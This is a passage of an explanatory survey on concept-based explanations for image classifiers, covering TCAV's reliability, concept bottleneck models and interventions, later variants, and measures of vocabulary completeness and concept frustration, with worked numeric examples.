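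Their remedy is to compute the cosine similarity between the CAVs of related concepts and check that the results make sense. They tried this on a network they had trained to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. CAVs for the features doctors look for were only 50% to 65% accurate when the comparison set was random pictures, and guessing would give 50%. Using pictures that experts had labeled as lacking the feature raised this to between 60% and 75%. The TCAV scores looked convincing, since many were consistent across layers and irregular features counted toward cancer, as a doctor would expect.

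With the second comparison set, however, the CAV for regular blood vessels was more similar to the one for irregular blood vessels than to any other, although the two concepts are opposites. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because both CAVs shared the same comparison pictures. They concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores, a problem that would have been missed by checking only whether the scores agreed with medical knowledge.

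A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the image. For the class "striped triangles on the left", Nicolson and colleagues obtained high scores for stripes on the left, but scores for stripes on the right were often no different from the random baseline. This difference was informative because position mattered for the class. But if a user's examples all happened to show stripes on the left, the CAV would represent a narrower concept than intended. Nicolson and colleagues recommend mapping how much each part of the image contributes to the CAV, which reveals the problem in networks whose activations preserve the image's layout.

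People can also cause a mismatch deliberately. Brown and Kvinge (2022, *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*) found that altering the concept examples can change the score substantially. They argue that anyone relying on such explanations has to secure the examples as well as the model.

### Layers that disagree

The user has to choose a layer, and different layers can give opposite results. In one Elements network, Nicolson and colleagues could detect shapes with more than 93% accuracy at every layer they tested. Yet "cross" counted toward the class "solid red squares" according to one layer's score and against it according to the next layer's. In a network trained on ordinary photographs, a late layer's score linked stripes to tigers and leopards, while the earlier layers' scores showed no effect.

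To find out how often layers disagree, Nicolson and colleagues computed a consistency score, |2(p − 0.5)|, where p is the share of layers whose TCAV score is above the random baseline. The consistency score is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they are evenly split. If six out of eight layers are above the baseline, p is 0.75 and the consistency score is 0.5. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for the photographs. Layers were evenly split for only 5.5% of the combinations of class and concept in Elements and 2.1% in the photographs, but 23% and 14%, respectively, had a consistency score of 0.5 or less.

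Scores from different layers can be expected to disagree somewhat, because adding a CAV to an activation in an early layer and then running the next layers usually doesn't have the same effect as adding the later layer's CAV directly. Nicolson and colleagues prove that the two can match for every input only if the computation between the layers is linear, apart from a part that repeats exactly with each step along the earlier CAV. Real networks are very unlikely to meet this condition, so the test at each layer uses a somewhat different version of the concept.

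It is good practice to test several layers and report all the results. Agreement makes a result more credible, but disagreement can be hard to resolve. Kim and colleagues treat layers near the output as influencing the prediction more directly, which would favor results from later layers. In the melanoma network, however, tests on two late layers gave opposite results for whether a ruler in the photograph made a cancer prediction more likely. The CAVs for the two layers differed in accuracy by less than 1%, and Nicolson and colleagues drew no conclusion.

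### Scores that change between runs

Even at a single layer, the score depends on which random pictures the user draws. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a user might get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. Their experiments on images, tables, text and models that combine images with text confirmed this, but in most of these settings the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as N grew.

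For example, suppose a new random sample tilts the CAV from (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.64, 0.77). The fifth zebra photograph's sensitivity changes from 0.2 to −0.12, while the other four keep their signs, so the TCAV score drops from 0.8 to 0.6. With a large enough sample, the sign for this photograph would stop changing, but the sign for a photograph whose true sensitivity is zero would still depend on whatever small error remained in the CAV.

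Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend dividing the random pictures among several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average falls as the number of runs grows. For users who need a stable CAV rather than a stable score, they recommend one large sample.

Schnoor and colleagues change the score by replacing each yes-or-no vote with Φ(S/τ). Here τ is the standard deviation of the sensitivity S across different samples, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A sensitivity of zero counts as 0.5, and a sensitivity of 2τ counts as about 0.98. If τ is 0.4 for all five zebras, the same tilt of the CAV lowers the new score only from 0.75 to 0.67.

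Schnoor and colleagues advise against dividing the pictures, because smaller samples make each CAV noisier and pull the average score toward 0.5. They prove that, if the errors in the CAV are normally distributed, a version of their score based on a single CAV has the same expected value as the average over several runs and no larger variance. They also tested the method on ten attributes and ten species from CUB. Their advice doesn't really contradict Wenkmann and Garreau's, since averaging over runs still helps anyone who uses the original yes-or-no count. Both remedies address only the noise from sampling, so a CAV that represents grass instead of stripes can still give a stable score.

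## Classifiers that predict concepts first

TCAV can't show that a classifier used a concept to reach its answer. The last step of a concept bottleneck model is known to use concept scores, because it computes the class only from them. Koh and colleagues describe the model as two functions, a concept predictor g that turns an input x into k concept scores, ĉ = g(x), and a class predictor f that turns those scores into a prediction, ŷ = f(ĉ).

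Almost any network can become a concept bottleneck model. Koh and colleagues resize one layer so that it produces one number per concept, and add a training penalty for every number that differs from its concept's label. The training examples therefore need concept labels as well as class labels, but classifying new inputs requires neither.

The design assumes that once the concepts are known, the input adds nothing about the class. Knab and colleagues write this independence assumption as y ⊥ x | c. Suppose two sparrow species share all six features but have tails of different lengths. A perfect concept predictor would give both the same scores, so no class predictor could tell them apart from those scores. Knab and colleagues note that when the assumption fails, the information missing from the concepts is either lost at the bottleneck or subject to leakage, where it passes through the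 scores in ways that the concept names don't account for.

### The loss and three ways to train

Training needs one measure of error for the class, L_Y, and one for each concept, L_C. Joint training adjusts both functions at once to minimize

Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

where i runs over the training examples and j over the concepts. The weight λ sets how much the concepts matter. If a photograph has a class error of 0.5 and its concept errors add up to 2, the loss is 2.5 with λ = 1, and most of it comes from the concepts. With λ = 0.01 the loss is 0.52, and training gains little by getting the concepts right. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network.

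Sequential training fits the concept predictor first, then freezes it and fits the class predictor to its scores. The class predictor can therefore learn to give less weight to a concept that the concept predictor detects badly. Independent training fits the class predictor to the true concept labels instead. In use, the class predictor then receives predicted scores, which can be quite different from those labels.

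### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues compared the three schemes on two tasks. The first was to grade the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 patients. Radiologists had also recorded signs of arthritis for each knee. Koh and colleagues dropped eight signs that were absent from at least 95% of the training images and kept ten, which describe bone spurs, hardened bone and narrowing of the joint space in different parts of the knee. The second task was to name the bird species in CUB photographs, using the 112 attributes left after the majority vote. The class predictor was a small three-layer network for knees and a single linear layer for birds.

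The table gives the errors on new images. The error for knees is the root mean square error, roughly the typical distance between the predicted grade and the radiologists' grade.

| Training | Knee grade error | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

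For knees, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as the ordinary network trained on all of it. For birds, the independent and sequential models made between six and seven more errors per hundred birds than the ordinary network, though Koh and colleagues call the models' accuracy comparable overall. The joint model closed most of this gap. Training could adjust its concept scores in whatever way improved species classification, and Koh and colleagues had set λ to only 0.01 for this task.

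A bottleneck can improve accuracy because the concept labels give the network extra guidance. Koh and colleagues analyzed a simple case in which the concepts are noisy linear functions of d input numbers and the target is a noisy linear function of k concepts. With many training examples, the excess error of an independently trained bottleneck, divided by that of direct prediction, is at most

(σ_Y² · k/d + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

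where σ_Y² and σ_C² are the variances of the noise in the target and the concepts. With 10 concepts, 100 inputs, σ_Y² = 9 and σ_C² = 1, the ratio is at most 1.9/10, or 0.19. The benefit is largest when the concepts are few and less noisy than the target. Real X-rays are far from this linear case, so the formula makes the knee result plausible without explaining it.

For the 9.3% in the last column of the table, Koh and colleagues used a post-hoc method, fitting linear classifiers to the ordinary network's activations much as one fits a concept activation vector. Most attributes are absent from most birds, so even a poor classifier can have a low error rate. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed attributes and false alarms, was 0.92 for the bottleneck models and 0.77 for the fitted classifiers. Anyone who already knows which concepts matter will therefore detect them more reliably by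 training the network to predict them than by looking for them afterwards.

In a further test, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, such as robins against the sky. They then shuffled the backgrounds for the test images. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of these images, and the bottleneck models in between 48.2% and 49.6%. A concept such as "black wings" occurs in many species, so it appeared against many backgrounds in training, which made any one background less useful for predicting it. Koh and colleagues don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to offer the same protection.

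### Correcting a concept score by hand

An intervention is a manual correction, such as changing the first sparrow's "striped chest" score from −1 to +1. In the bird models that Koh and colleagues trained sequentially or jointly, the class predictor takes logits as input, which are scores that can have any value. A logit ℓ corresponds to the probability 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), so 0 means 50% and 2 means about 88%.

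A user can see that a bird has a striped chest but not what logit to give that concept. Koh and colleagues therefore set the logit to its 95th percentile over the training photographs if the concept is present, and to its 5th percentile if it is absent. The following table shows this for another Savannah sparrow. All the numbers are invented, including the 95th percentile of 2.5 for "striped chest". A positive total means Savannah and a negative one means Le Conte's.

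| Feature | Probability | Logit | Weight | Product | Product after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-colored eyebrow | 0.73 | 1.0 | −1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Warm-colored chest | 0.12 | −2.0 | −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Plain sides | 0.73 | 1.0 | −1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Crested head | 0.27 | −1.0 | +1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| White throat | 0.88 | 2.0 | +1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Striped chest | 0.18 | −1.5 | +2 | −3.0 | 5.0 |
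| Total | | | | −2.0 | 6.0 |

The model fails to detect the stripes on the bird's chest and classifies the bird as a Le Conte's sparrow. When the user marks the chest as striped, the logit rises from −1.5 to 2.5 and the prediction changes to Savannah sparrow. The model also wrongly detected plain sides, and the user's correction doesn't fix that mistake.

The choice of percentile is somewhat arbitrary. Koh and colleagues also trained a joint model whose class predictor takes probabilities as input, so a user can make a correction by entering 0 or 1. Corrections helped this model more, but its error rate without any corrections was higher, at 22.4% instead of 19.9%.

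An intervention changes a number in the model, so its effect may differ from that of changing the actual bird or patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling score can then improve the predicted grade, even though reducing the swelling would not treat the disease.

### How much the corrections help

Koh and colleagues measured the benefit by replacing predicted scores with the recorded labels, as if an expert had supplied them. For knees, they ranked the concepts by how much correcting each one helped on a separate set of images, and corrected them in that order. Two corrections reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For birds, they corrected related attributes together, so that one answer about wing color settled every wing-color attribute. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they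 had corrected several groups, partly because they chose the groups at random.

The effect of corrections depended on how the model was trained. The independent knee model was slightly worse than the others without corrections but the best once all ten concepts were corrected, which makes sense because its class predictor had learned from true concept labels. In a joint knee model with λ = 0.01, corrections slightly increased the error because the scores no longer matched the concepts well. Corrections also helped less when Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer class predictor for knees with a linear one, even though the two were about equally accurate beforehand. They had no explanation for this result, which is inconvenient because a linear class predictor is the easiest kind to interpret.

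These gains are probably larger than a real expert would achieve. Because the bird labels describe the species, each correction gives the model information about the right answer that may not be visible in the picture. Koh and colleagues limited this by giving the model the species' label for a body part only when that part was visible, but they acknowledge that the results are still optimistic.

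The knee labels have a similar problem. Radiologists assessed signs other than joint-space narrowing only in people who had reached a certain grade of arthritis in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues entered zeros for those signs in everyone else. Some of the "corrected" zeros therefore reflect the arthritis grade that the model was supposed to predict.

### Replacing each score with a vector

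To loosen the limit that a vocabulary places on accuracy, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, give each concept a list of numbers instead of a single score. For every input, the network computes two vectors per concept, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent". It then estimates the probability p that the concept is present and mixes the two:

ĉ = p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻

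The class predictor reads the mixed vectors of all the concepts. To correct a concept, a user sets p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prepare the model for these corrections by replacing each concept's p with the true label with a probability of 25% during training. A separate vector for absence is also useful because, as Knab and colleagues point out, a score of zero in an ordinary bottleneck can mean that the concept is absent, that the evidence for it is weak, or that nobody can tell whether it is present.

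On CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained models with only six concepts to distinguish 256 classes. The concept embedding model was about 5% more accurate than a network trained without concepts, and correcting its concepts improved its predictions. A hybrid model that adds unnamed numbers to the bottleneck was also accurate, but correcting its concepts had little effect on its predictions.

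Six yes-or-no answers have only 64 possible combinations, so a model that received nothing else could not tell 256 classes apart. The improvement in accuracy must therefore come from information in the vectors that is missing from the displayed probabilities.

Suppose the model gives "striped chest" a probability of 0.2 in two photographs of Savannah sparrows, and the class predictor adds up the two entries of the concept's vector as evidence for Savannah. If the first photograph has c⁺ = (2, 1) and c⁻ = (−1, 0), the mixed vector is (−0.4, 0.2), which contributes −0.2. When a user corrects the probability to 1, the vector becomes (2, 1) and contributes 3. If the second photograph has c⁺ = (1, −2), a user who sees the same probability and makes the same correction gets a contribution of −1, which counts against Savannah.

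Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that the vectors stay tied to their concepts because the concept labels guide the training of the whole vector. As evidence, they show that the "white wings" vectors for photographs of birds form two clear clusters, one for birds with white wings and one for birds without. Within each cluster, however, the vectors for birds of the same species lie close together, so they also carry information about the species.

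Their test with wrong corrections supports the same conclusion. A few wrong corrections reduced the model's accuracy only slightly, which they suggest is because even the wrong vector contains information about the class. This protects users from their own mistakes, but it also means that the predicted class depends on more than the concepts users can see.

### A path around the concepts

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from an already trained network. They keep it fixed up to a late layer and find a concept activation vector for each concept, typically from 50 pictures with the concept and 50 without. An input's score for a concept is the dot product of the input's activation at that layer with the concept's vector, divided by the vector's squared length. A linear class predictor computes the class from these scores. It is trained with a penalty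 that pushes many of its weights to zero so that people can read the rest. If a concept has no labeled pictures, CLIP's vector for a phrase can replace the concept activation vector.

The result is a new classifier that keeps the original network's lower layers. Its weights explain its own predictions, but the original network may classify images differently. The new classifier is also less accurate. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% for the original network to 52.0% for the version with 170 concepts. On CUB the drop was smaller, from 61.2% to 58.8%. These CUB figures are lower than those of Koh and colleagues because the starting network was weaker.

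Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured how often a model ranks a malignant skin lesion above a benign one. The rate fell only from 96.3% for the original model to 94.7% for the model that used eight concepts. On a second collection of lesions, it fell from 82.1% to 73.6%, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the two models match there.

To recover the lost accuracy, they add a residual path, a second linear predictor that reads the original activation directly. The class score becomes

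f(ĉ) + r(a)

where a is the activation and r is the residual predictor. They train r only after fixing the concept part, so that it fills in what the concepts miss. This raised the accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 68.0%, and on the second set of lesions it raised the ranking figure to 80.1%.

The concept weights stay the same, and a user can remove r to see what the concepts alone would predict. But the explanation now covers only part of the calculation. If a residual path contributed −7 to the total for the sparrow in the table, correcting the striped chest would leave that total at −1, and the classifier would still answer Le Conte's.

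Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that such a side channel may use the same concept that the user is correcting, so the user can't cleanly change that concept alone. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found signs of this when they edited whole models. They trained classifiers on misleading pictures, such as tables that always appeared with a dog, and then removed the weight that linked "dog" to "table". After they rescaled the remaining weights, average accuracy across ten tests, such as recognizing tables without dogs, rose by 9.3 percentage points without the residual path and by 5.8 points with it. The difference was smaller when 30 volunteers chose which concepts to remove from models with a different vocabulary, with gains of 9.9 points without the path and 9.4 points with it.

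*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) studied corrections to individual predictions by adding a residual path to post-hoc bottlenecks on datasets where they had responded poorly to corrections. Accuracy improved slightly, but the benefit of each further correction did not change significantly. The residual path therefore compensates for missing concepts but does not make the existing ones more useful to correct.

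Good accuracy doesn't show that the named concepts matter, even without a residual path. If the vocabulary has as many independent directions as the activation has entries, a linear class predictor can reproduce any linear classifier on that activation, whatever the directions are called. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) therefore proposes replacing the concept directions with random ones and checking how accurate the model remains.

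### Corrections that spread to other concepts

In the designs described so far, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a yellow warbler whose main color the model has missed. If a user corrects the main color to yellow, a yellow crown should also become more likely, but an ordinary bottleneck doesn't change the crown's score.

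Their model predicts a joint normal distribution for the logits of all the concepts. It has a mean μ for each concept, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the concepts vary together. If a user moves the logit of concept s from μₛ to η, the mean of every other concept j changes to

μⱼ + (Σⱼₛ / Σₛₛ)(η − μₛ)

In the sparrow example, the correction raised the logit for "striped chest" by 4. Suppose that logit has a variance of 4 and a covariance of −2 with the logit for "plain sides", because striped birds rarely have plain sides. The mean of the "plain sides" logit then changes by (−2/4) × 4 = −2, from 1 to −1. The concept's probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27, so the user's correction also fixes the mistaken prediction of plain sides.

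In this model, setting a corrected concept's logit to a percentile can move it the wrong way. If the logit for "striped chest" were already 3 and a user confirmed the stripes, replacing it with the 95th percentile, 2.5, would lower it and push the other concepts in the wrong direction. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead move the logit in the direction of the correction, as far as a confidence region around the prediction allows. For a single concept and a 95% region, the limit is 1.96 standard deviations.

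To prevent leakage, the model draws zeros and ones at random from the concept probabilities and passes only these to the class predictor. It then averages the class predictions over many draws. Vandenhirtz and colleagues report that correcting concepts improves accuracy more than in earlier designs, on both synthetic data and photographs.

In exchange, users give up some control, because a correction also changes concepts they haven't checked. A mistaken correction can therefore do more damage, and even a correct one can introduce errors for an unusual bird. It is also harder to see why a score changed. The model can use one covariance matrix for the whole dataset, which people can inspect as a single table of related concepts, or predict a new matrix for every input. Vandenhirtz and colleagues recommend the second option by default because it is more flexible, although it doesn't provide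 a single table to inspect.

Spreading corrections doesn't add missing concepts. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the stochastic model with a residual path. It puts unnamed residual variables, usually 20, into the same joint distribution as the concepts, so that correcting a concept also updates the residual. An extra loss term penalizes wrong class predictions made when all the concepts are set to their true values, which discourages the model from ignoring corrections.

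Marcou and colleagues tested this on reduced vocabularies, such as 22 of the 112 CUB attributes. They report that accuracy was better than with competing designs and that corrections remained effective. The approach works only if the residual variables are related to the concepts without duplicating them. As with any residual path, part of the decision also doesn't correspond to any named concept.

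### Designs in use by 2026

Most models in the survey by Knab and colleagues still use the basic form that Koh and colleagues proposed. Linear class predictors are by far the most common, and most models represent each concept by a continuous score. Only five of the surveyed papers represent concepts by probability distributions, as Vandenhirtz and colleagues do. Joint and sequential training are both common, and neither dominates. Independent training is less common, since it may require concept labels for both stages.

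The larger change is in the first stage, where many recent models use a language model and a pretrained network such as CLIP instead of human labels. These models resemble the post-hoc design of Yuksekgonul and colleagues more than the original knee and bird models. Avoiding the cost of labeling may explain their popularity better than any proven advantage in concept quality. Knab and colleagues found no standard benchmark that measures accuracy, concept quality and the effect of corrections together.

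## Why concepts that fit a particular task are hard to produce

Residual paths and concept vectors exist because a vocabulary rarely contains everything a classifier needs. A better vocabulary would be a more direct remedy, but it must meet four demands at once: people must understand each concept, each concept must be detectable from the data, the whole set must carry enough information to predict the class, and the set must be short enough to read. A change that helps meet one demand often makes another harder to meet.

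### Sparrows and skin lesions

The six sparrow features are easy to understand and quick to check, but they separate only two species. For all 200 species in CUB, Koh and colleagues used 112 attributes, far more than anyone would check for each photograph. More precise terms might distinguish more species with fewer concepts. For example, a birdwatcher learns more from "rufous" than from "warm-colored". But many beginners don't know the word, and people who label photographs may not apply it consistently. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (Kumar, 2026) describes concept labels for images as costly and subjective.

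Doctors already have a vocabulary for skin lesions, but a network's activations may not represent it well, as Nicolson and colleagues found with their melanoma network. Some useful properties, such as whether a mole has changed in recent months, can't be seen in a single photograph. A short list of concepts can also leave out too much, which may be why the eight-concept lesion classifier of Yuksekgonul and colleagues did clearly worse than the original network on one of their two image collections.

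A model may also fail to learn a concept that always occurs with another in the data. If red heads and red wings always occurred together in a dataset of birds, a detector could match the "red head" labels by using only the wings. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept Based Models* (Heidemann, 2023) observes that few researchers had asked whether their datasets allow a model to learn the concepts. It proposes training a separate model for each concept and adjusting the weight of images that show only one of the correlated concepts. It reports promising first results, but the reweighting can't help if the dataset contains no such images.

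### Measuring whether a vocabulary is sufficient

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for how much of the necessary information a vocabulary carries. They split a trained network f into a lower part, which computes an activation, and an upper part h, which computes the class from it. They then reduce each activation to its concept scores v(x), and train a small extra network g to turn those scores back into an activation that h can classify. The completeness of the vocabulary is

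η = ( sup_g P[y = argmax h(g(v(x)))] − a_r ) / ( P[y = argmax f(x)] − a_r )

Here y is the true class and argmax picks the class with the highest predicted probability. The first probability is the accuracy from concept scores alone with the best possible g, the second is the accuracy of the full network, and a_r is the accuracy of random guessing. Suppose guessing is right 50% of the time, the full network 90% and the concepts alone 80%. Completeness is then

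(0.8 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75

so the concepts preserve three quarters of the network's advantage over guessing.

Yeh and colleagues keep h fixed because the score should depend on the network they want to explain and because training only g takes much less computation. But the formula measures accuracy rather than agreement with the network. Two versions of a two-class classifier can both be 90% accurate and still disagree on up to 20% of inputs, so a completeness of 1 doesn't prove that the concepts reproduce the network's decisions.

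*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) gives a simple case with one yes-or-no concept and two possible predictions, where g does not need to be trained. Suppose half the photographs show a striped chest, and the model predicts "Savannah" for 90% of those and 30% of the rest, and "Le Conte's" otherwise. The best guess from the concept alone is Savannah for striped birds and Le Conte's for the others. It matches the model's prediction for 90% of the first group and 70% of the second, or 80% overall.

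Completeness is a property of the whole set of concepts. In the smallest version of an example from Yeh and colleagues, a network answers "yes" when exactly one of two independent concepts is present, and each concept appears in half the inputs. Predicting the answer from one concept is no better than guessing, so each concept alone has a completeness of 0, but the pair has a completeness of 1. TCAV could miss both concepts, because moving toward one raises the "yes" score only when the other is absent. To divide the credit, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each concept adds over every order in which the concepts could join the set. Here a concept adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so each receives 0.5.

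Knab and colleagues note that people seldom know the complete set of concepts in advance. Even a complete set can be long or hard to accept as a reason. For a network that recognizes 50 kinds of animals, Yeh and colleagues used an algorithm that found 53 concepts in the network's activations. One was the texture of grass, which mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats because their pictures tend to show it. Grass may well help the network recognize these animals, but people wouldn't define them by it.

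### Explanations that change with the example pictures

Post-hoc methods usually take their concept vocabulary from whatever image dataset already has concept labels. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much the choice of dataset matters. They explained one classifier, trained to recognize 365 kinds of scenes, using ADE20k (19,733 images) and then Pascal (10,103 images), which both have labels for objects and their parts.

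The simplest method Ramaswamy and colleagues tried fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's answer from the human labels. With labels from the ADE20k collection, the most important concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With labels from the Pascal collection, they were plaything and road. "Dog" was important for cornfields with Pascal but not with ADE20k. They also tried NetDissect, which names single units in a network after the concepts they respond to. Of 123 units, 60 received very different names from the two collections. For example, one unit was named for pool tables with ADE20k and for horses with Pascal.

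Ramaswamy and colleagues then fitted two concept activation vectors, one on each collection, for each of 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the combined data. Both collections produced good detectors. On average, a detector ranked a picture with the concept above one without it about 92% of the time in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1, which means they were nearly perpendicular. They suspect that differences between the collections caused this. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

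The low cosine similarity may exaggerate how much the detectors disagree. If two entries of an activation always have the same value, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rank every picture identically even though their cosine similarity is 0. Testing the Pascal detectors on ADE20k pictures would check the disagreement more directly. But two detectors that agree on every picture can still give different TCAV scores, because TCAV depends on how the class score changes along each direction.

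Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using example pictures similar to the ones the classifier was trained on, but they concede that this is difficult because few large collections have concept labels.

### Concepts that are harder to detect than the class

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" suggests that the network recognizes the toilet and infers the bathroom from it. That would be odd if toilets were harder to recognize than bathrooms. To check whether concepts are harder to recognize than classes, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear detectors for the concepts on the activations of a general photo classifier. They measured both concepts and classes by normalized average precision, which is higher the more consistently a detector ranks pictures with the property above those without it. The measure also corrects for how rare the property is.

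For the scene classifier, the median detection score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for classes. For CUB, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. Ten random scene classes were also tested with a method that explains a prediction as a weighted sum of concepts. Every class had at least one concept in its top five that was harder to detect than the class itself. For bathrooms, which scored 43.3%, all five concepts were harder to detect, with scores ranging from 39.9% for toilet to 9.6% for screen door.

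A network could recognize a class more reliably than it recognizes any of the concepts it uses, because weak evidence can add up. For example, five detectors that are each right 70% of the time, and make their mistakes independently, are right 84% of the time by majority vote. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that a correct explanation must use concepts that are easy to learn.

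The comparison also favors the classes because their figures come from a network trained to recognize them. Training a network on the concepts, as Koh and colleagues did, gives much better detectors. But a post-hoc method has to use the network's existing activations, so weak detectors are a real problem for such methods.

### How many concepts people will read

Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked 125 paid online workers to use explanations of different lengths. Each worker saw ten pictures. In most groups, workers marked which of 8, 16 or 32 listed concepts were present in each picture, while an interface updated the scores of four possible classes. They then chose the class they thought the model had predicted. Another group saw example pictures of each class instead of concepts. For the groups with concepts, the last column of the table uses the class with the highest score. Guessing would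 be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Present concepts that workers marked | Median time per picture | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Longer lists of concepts took people more time and led them to miss more concepts, without helping them predict the model's output. Concepts also had only a small advantage over example pictures relative to the variation within each group, where standard deviations were 22 to 30 percentage points.

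The workers then saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts matched the model, and chose the length they preferred. Of the workers, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore propose a limit of 32 concepts per explanation. By comparison, Broden, the larger collection from which they took ADE20k and Pascal, has labels for nearly 1,200 concepts.

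The limit of 32 concepts describes what people with little knowledge of machine learning prefer. The results do not change suddenly at that number, and Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that a developer looking for errors might accept a longer list. The prediction task also used only pictures for which the explanation, given correct labels, pointed to the model's answer. It therefore excluded the cases where a longer list would help most, by correcting a wrong explanation.

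One approach is to keep a long vocabulary of concepts but use only a few for each input. Another is to limit how many concepts have nonzero weight in the class predictor. Knab and colleagues found few systematic comparisons of the two.

### Concept frustration

A missing concept can distort how the existing concepts relate to each other. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, March 2026) is named after this effect and illustrates it with a traveler who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance from the North and South Poles. The traveler expects one distance to grow whenever the other shrinks. But someone who dives into the ocean can get closer to both poles at once, which the traveler can't explain without the concept of depth.

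To detect such conflicts, Parisini and colleagues train three models on the same activations. A concept bottleneck model provides a direction for each known concept. A sparse autoencoder, which is a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few learned features, provides a direction for each feature. An ordinary classifier provides a way to compare these directions by their effect on the task. The similarity of two directions u and w is

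sim(u, w) = uᵀFw / (√(uᵀFu) · √(wᵀFw))

where F is the average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ over activations for which the classifier is unsure. Here p is the predicted probability of one class and g is the gradient of its logit. Without F, the formula would be the usual cosine similarity.

Suppose two known concepts have a similarity of 0.2, and a learned feature has a similarity of 0.6 to one and −0.5 to the other. The positive similarity between the concepts is a sign that they go together, but the negative product of the other two similarities, −0.3, is a sign that they conflict. The feature therefore frustrates the pair. The pair's frustration is the size of the largest conflicting product among all the features, or zero if no feature conflicts.

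Parisini and colleagues also derived the best accuracy that a model can reach with only the known concepts, assuming normally distributed data and a linear task. With one known concept of variance 1, it is

accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) · arctan(|w| / s)

where w is the known concept's weight, including what it reveals about the missing concepts, and s is the standard deviation of everything it can't reveal. Suppose its own weight is 2 and s is 1. If the known concept is unrelated to the missing one, w stays at 2 and the accuracy is 85%. If their correlation adds 1 to w, the accuracy rises to 90%, and if it subtracts 1, the accuracy falls to 75%. A missing concept can therefore do more damage when it works against the known ones than when it is unrelated to them.

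In tests on 600 simulated datasets, concept bottleneck models became less accurate and predicted the known concepts less well when missing concepts contradicted the relationships among the known ones. An ordinary classifier did equally well whether the missing concepts contradicted or reinforced those relationships. The frustration measure was higher in the contradictory datasets, but a version based on plain cosine similarity did not reliably differ between the two kinds of dataset.

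Two more tests used real data. The first was detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, where positive and negative sentiment rarely occur together but both tend to accompany strong emotion. The second was telling gulls from terns in CUB, with white upperparts and a gull-like shape as the known concepts and a solid wing pattern as the missing one. In both tests, adding the missing concept to the model reduced the frustration between the other two.

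This is modest evidence. Each comparison used ten splits of one dataset and had a p-value of 0.0488, just below the usual 0.05 threshold. Parisini and colleagues also chose concepts that they knew would conflict, so the tests don't show that the measure can help someone find a concept nobody has thought of.

The measure also has a mathematical weakness. If the ordinary classifier's logit is a linear function, g is the same everywhere. Every similarity is then +1 or −1, in a pattern that can never conflict, so frustration is zero however poor the vocabulary is. Frustration is also zero for the best possible classifier on the simulated task, because its gradient always points in one direction. The frustration measured in the simulations must therefore come from differences between the trained classifier and the ideal one.

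### Words and relations that need context

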